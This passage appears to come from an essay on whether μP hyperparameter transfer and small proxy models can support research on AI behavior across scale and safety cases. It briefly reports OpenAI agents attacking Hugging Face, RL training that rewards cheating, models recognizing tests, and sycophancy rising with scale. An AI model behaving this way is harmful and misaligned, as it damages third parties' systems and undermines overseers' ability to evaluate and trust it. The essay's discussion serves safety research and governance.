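μP can still make research on behavior across sizes more reliable. Under SP, a learning rate that suits one width can leave a wider model badly tuned, as in Lingle's sweeps. Someone who compared the honesty of two such models would be comparing a well-tuned small model with a badly tuned large one. If they differed, neither width nor bad tuning could be ruled out as the cause.

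*LpWM* (2026) compares world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, at widths from 384 to 4,096. These models predict an internal representation of what comes next instead of the raw input. The paper uses μP so that differences between widths reflect what the models learned, not how well one learning rate suited each width. Saving on tuning was not the reason for using it. The learning rate transferred across width with occasional exceptions, so μP reduced the learning rate's effect on the comparison but did not remove it.

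The same approach would strengthen a study of model behavior. If sycophancy rose smoothly across five model sizes that were about equally well tuned, researchers could be more confident that scale caused the increase and would have a better basis for extrapolating to a sixth size. Accidental differences in tuning have misled researchers before, as in the 2020 experiments on the best shape for a language model.

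Even with cleaner comparisons, researchers still need to measure the behavior, because a smooth trend can reverse beyond the largest model tested, as it did for hindsight neglect. Larger models also usually train on more data, which μP's width rules do not correct for. And there is no reason to expect the learning rate that minimizes the loss to minimize dishonest answers. Two models could each use their best learning rate for predicting text but differ considerably in how far that rate is from the best one for honesty.

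### Small models in safety arguments

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Hyperparameter transfer could support a narrow claim in such an argument, for instance that a training run is unlikely to diverge. To support a claim about the model's behavior, the argument would also need the premise that the proxy's behavior carries over along with its learning rate, and there is no evidence for that premise.

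OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for frontier training in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, during the RL stage developers should clean up training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and monitor agents. They should also use checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a frontier run to attack their own containment systems. thezvi's outline of the same guidelines also includes analyzing earlier runs, hearing formal dissents and getting approval from senior leaders. Neither account mentions μP or small proxy models as evidence about a larger model's behavior. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

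OpenAI came closer to using small-scale evidence a month earlier. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold. According to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI was meanwhile conducting "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess behavior and gather evidence of alignment. This could mean smaller networks, or shorter RL runs on a network of the same size. Shorter runs on the same network would be more informative, because OpenAI would only have to extrapolate the effect of additional training. With smaller networks, all the difficulties of extrapolating across size would apply as well.

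OpenAI's later policy relies mainly on evidence from the model itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It assumes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring then. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI adds that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. If that is true of evidence from a full-size predecessor with the same kind of later training and tools, evidence from a proxy that has had neither is even less likely to be enough.

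Small runs could also help companies follow the shared limits on development that Pachocki proposes. He suggests that companies agree not to train past a certain perplexity, among other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. But if companies did agree on a limit, they could use well-tuned small runs and a scaling law to estimate, before training a larger model, whether it would cross the limit and they would have to stop and do more safety work. OpenAI proposes that permission to pass the first limit depend mainly on how well people can monitor the models.
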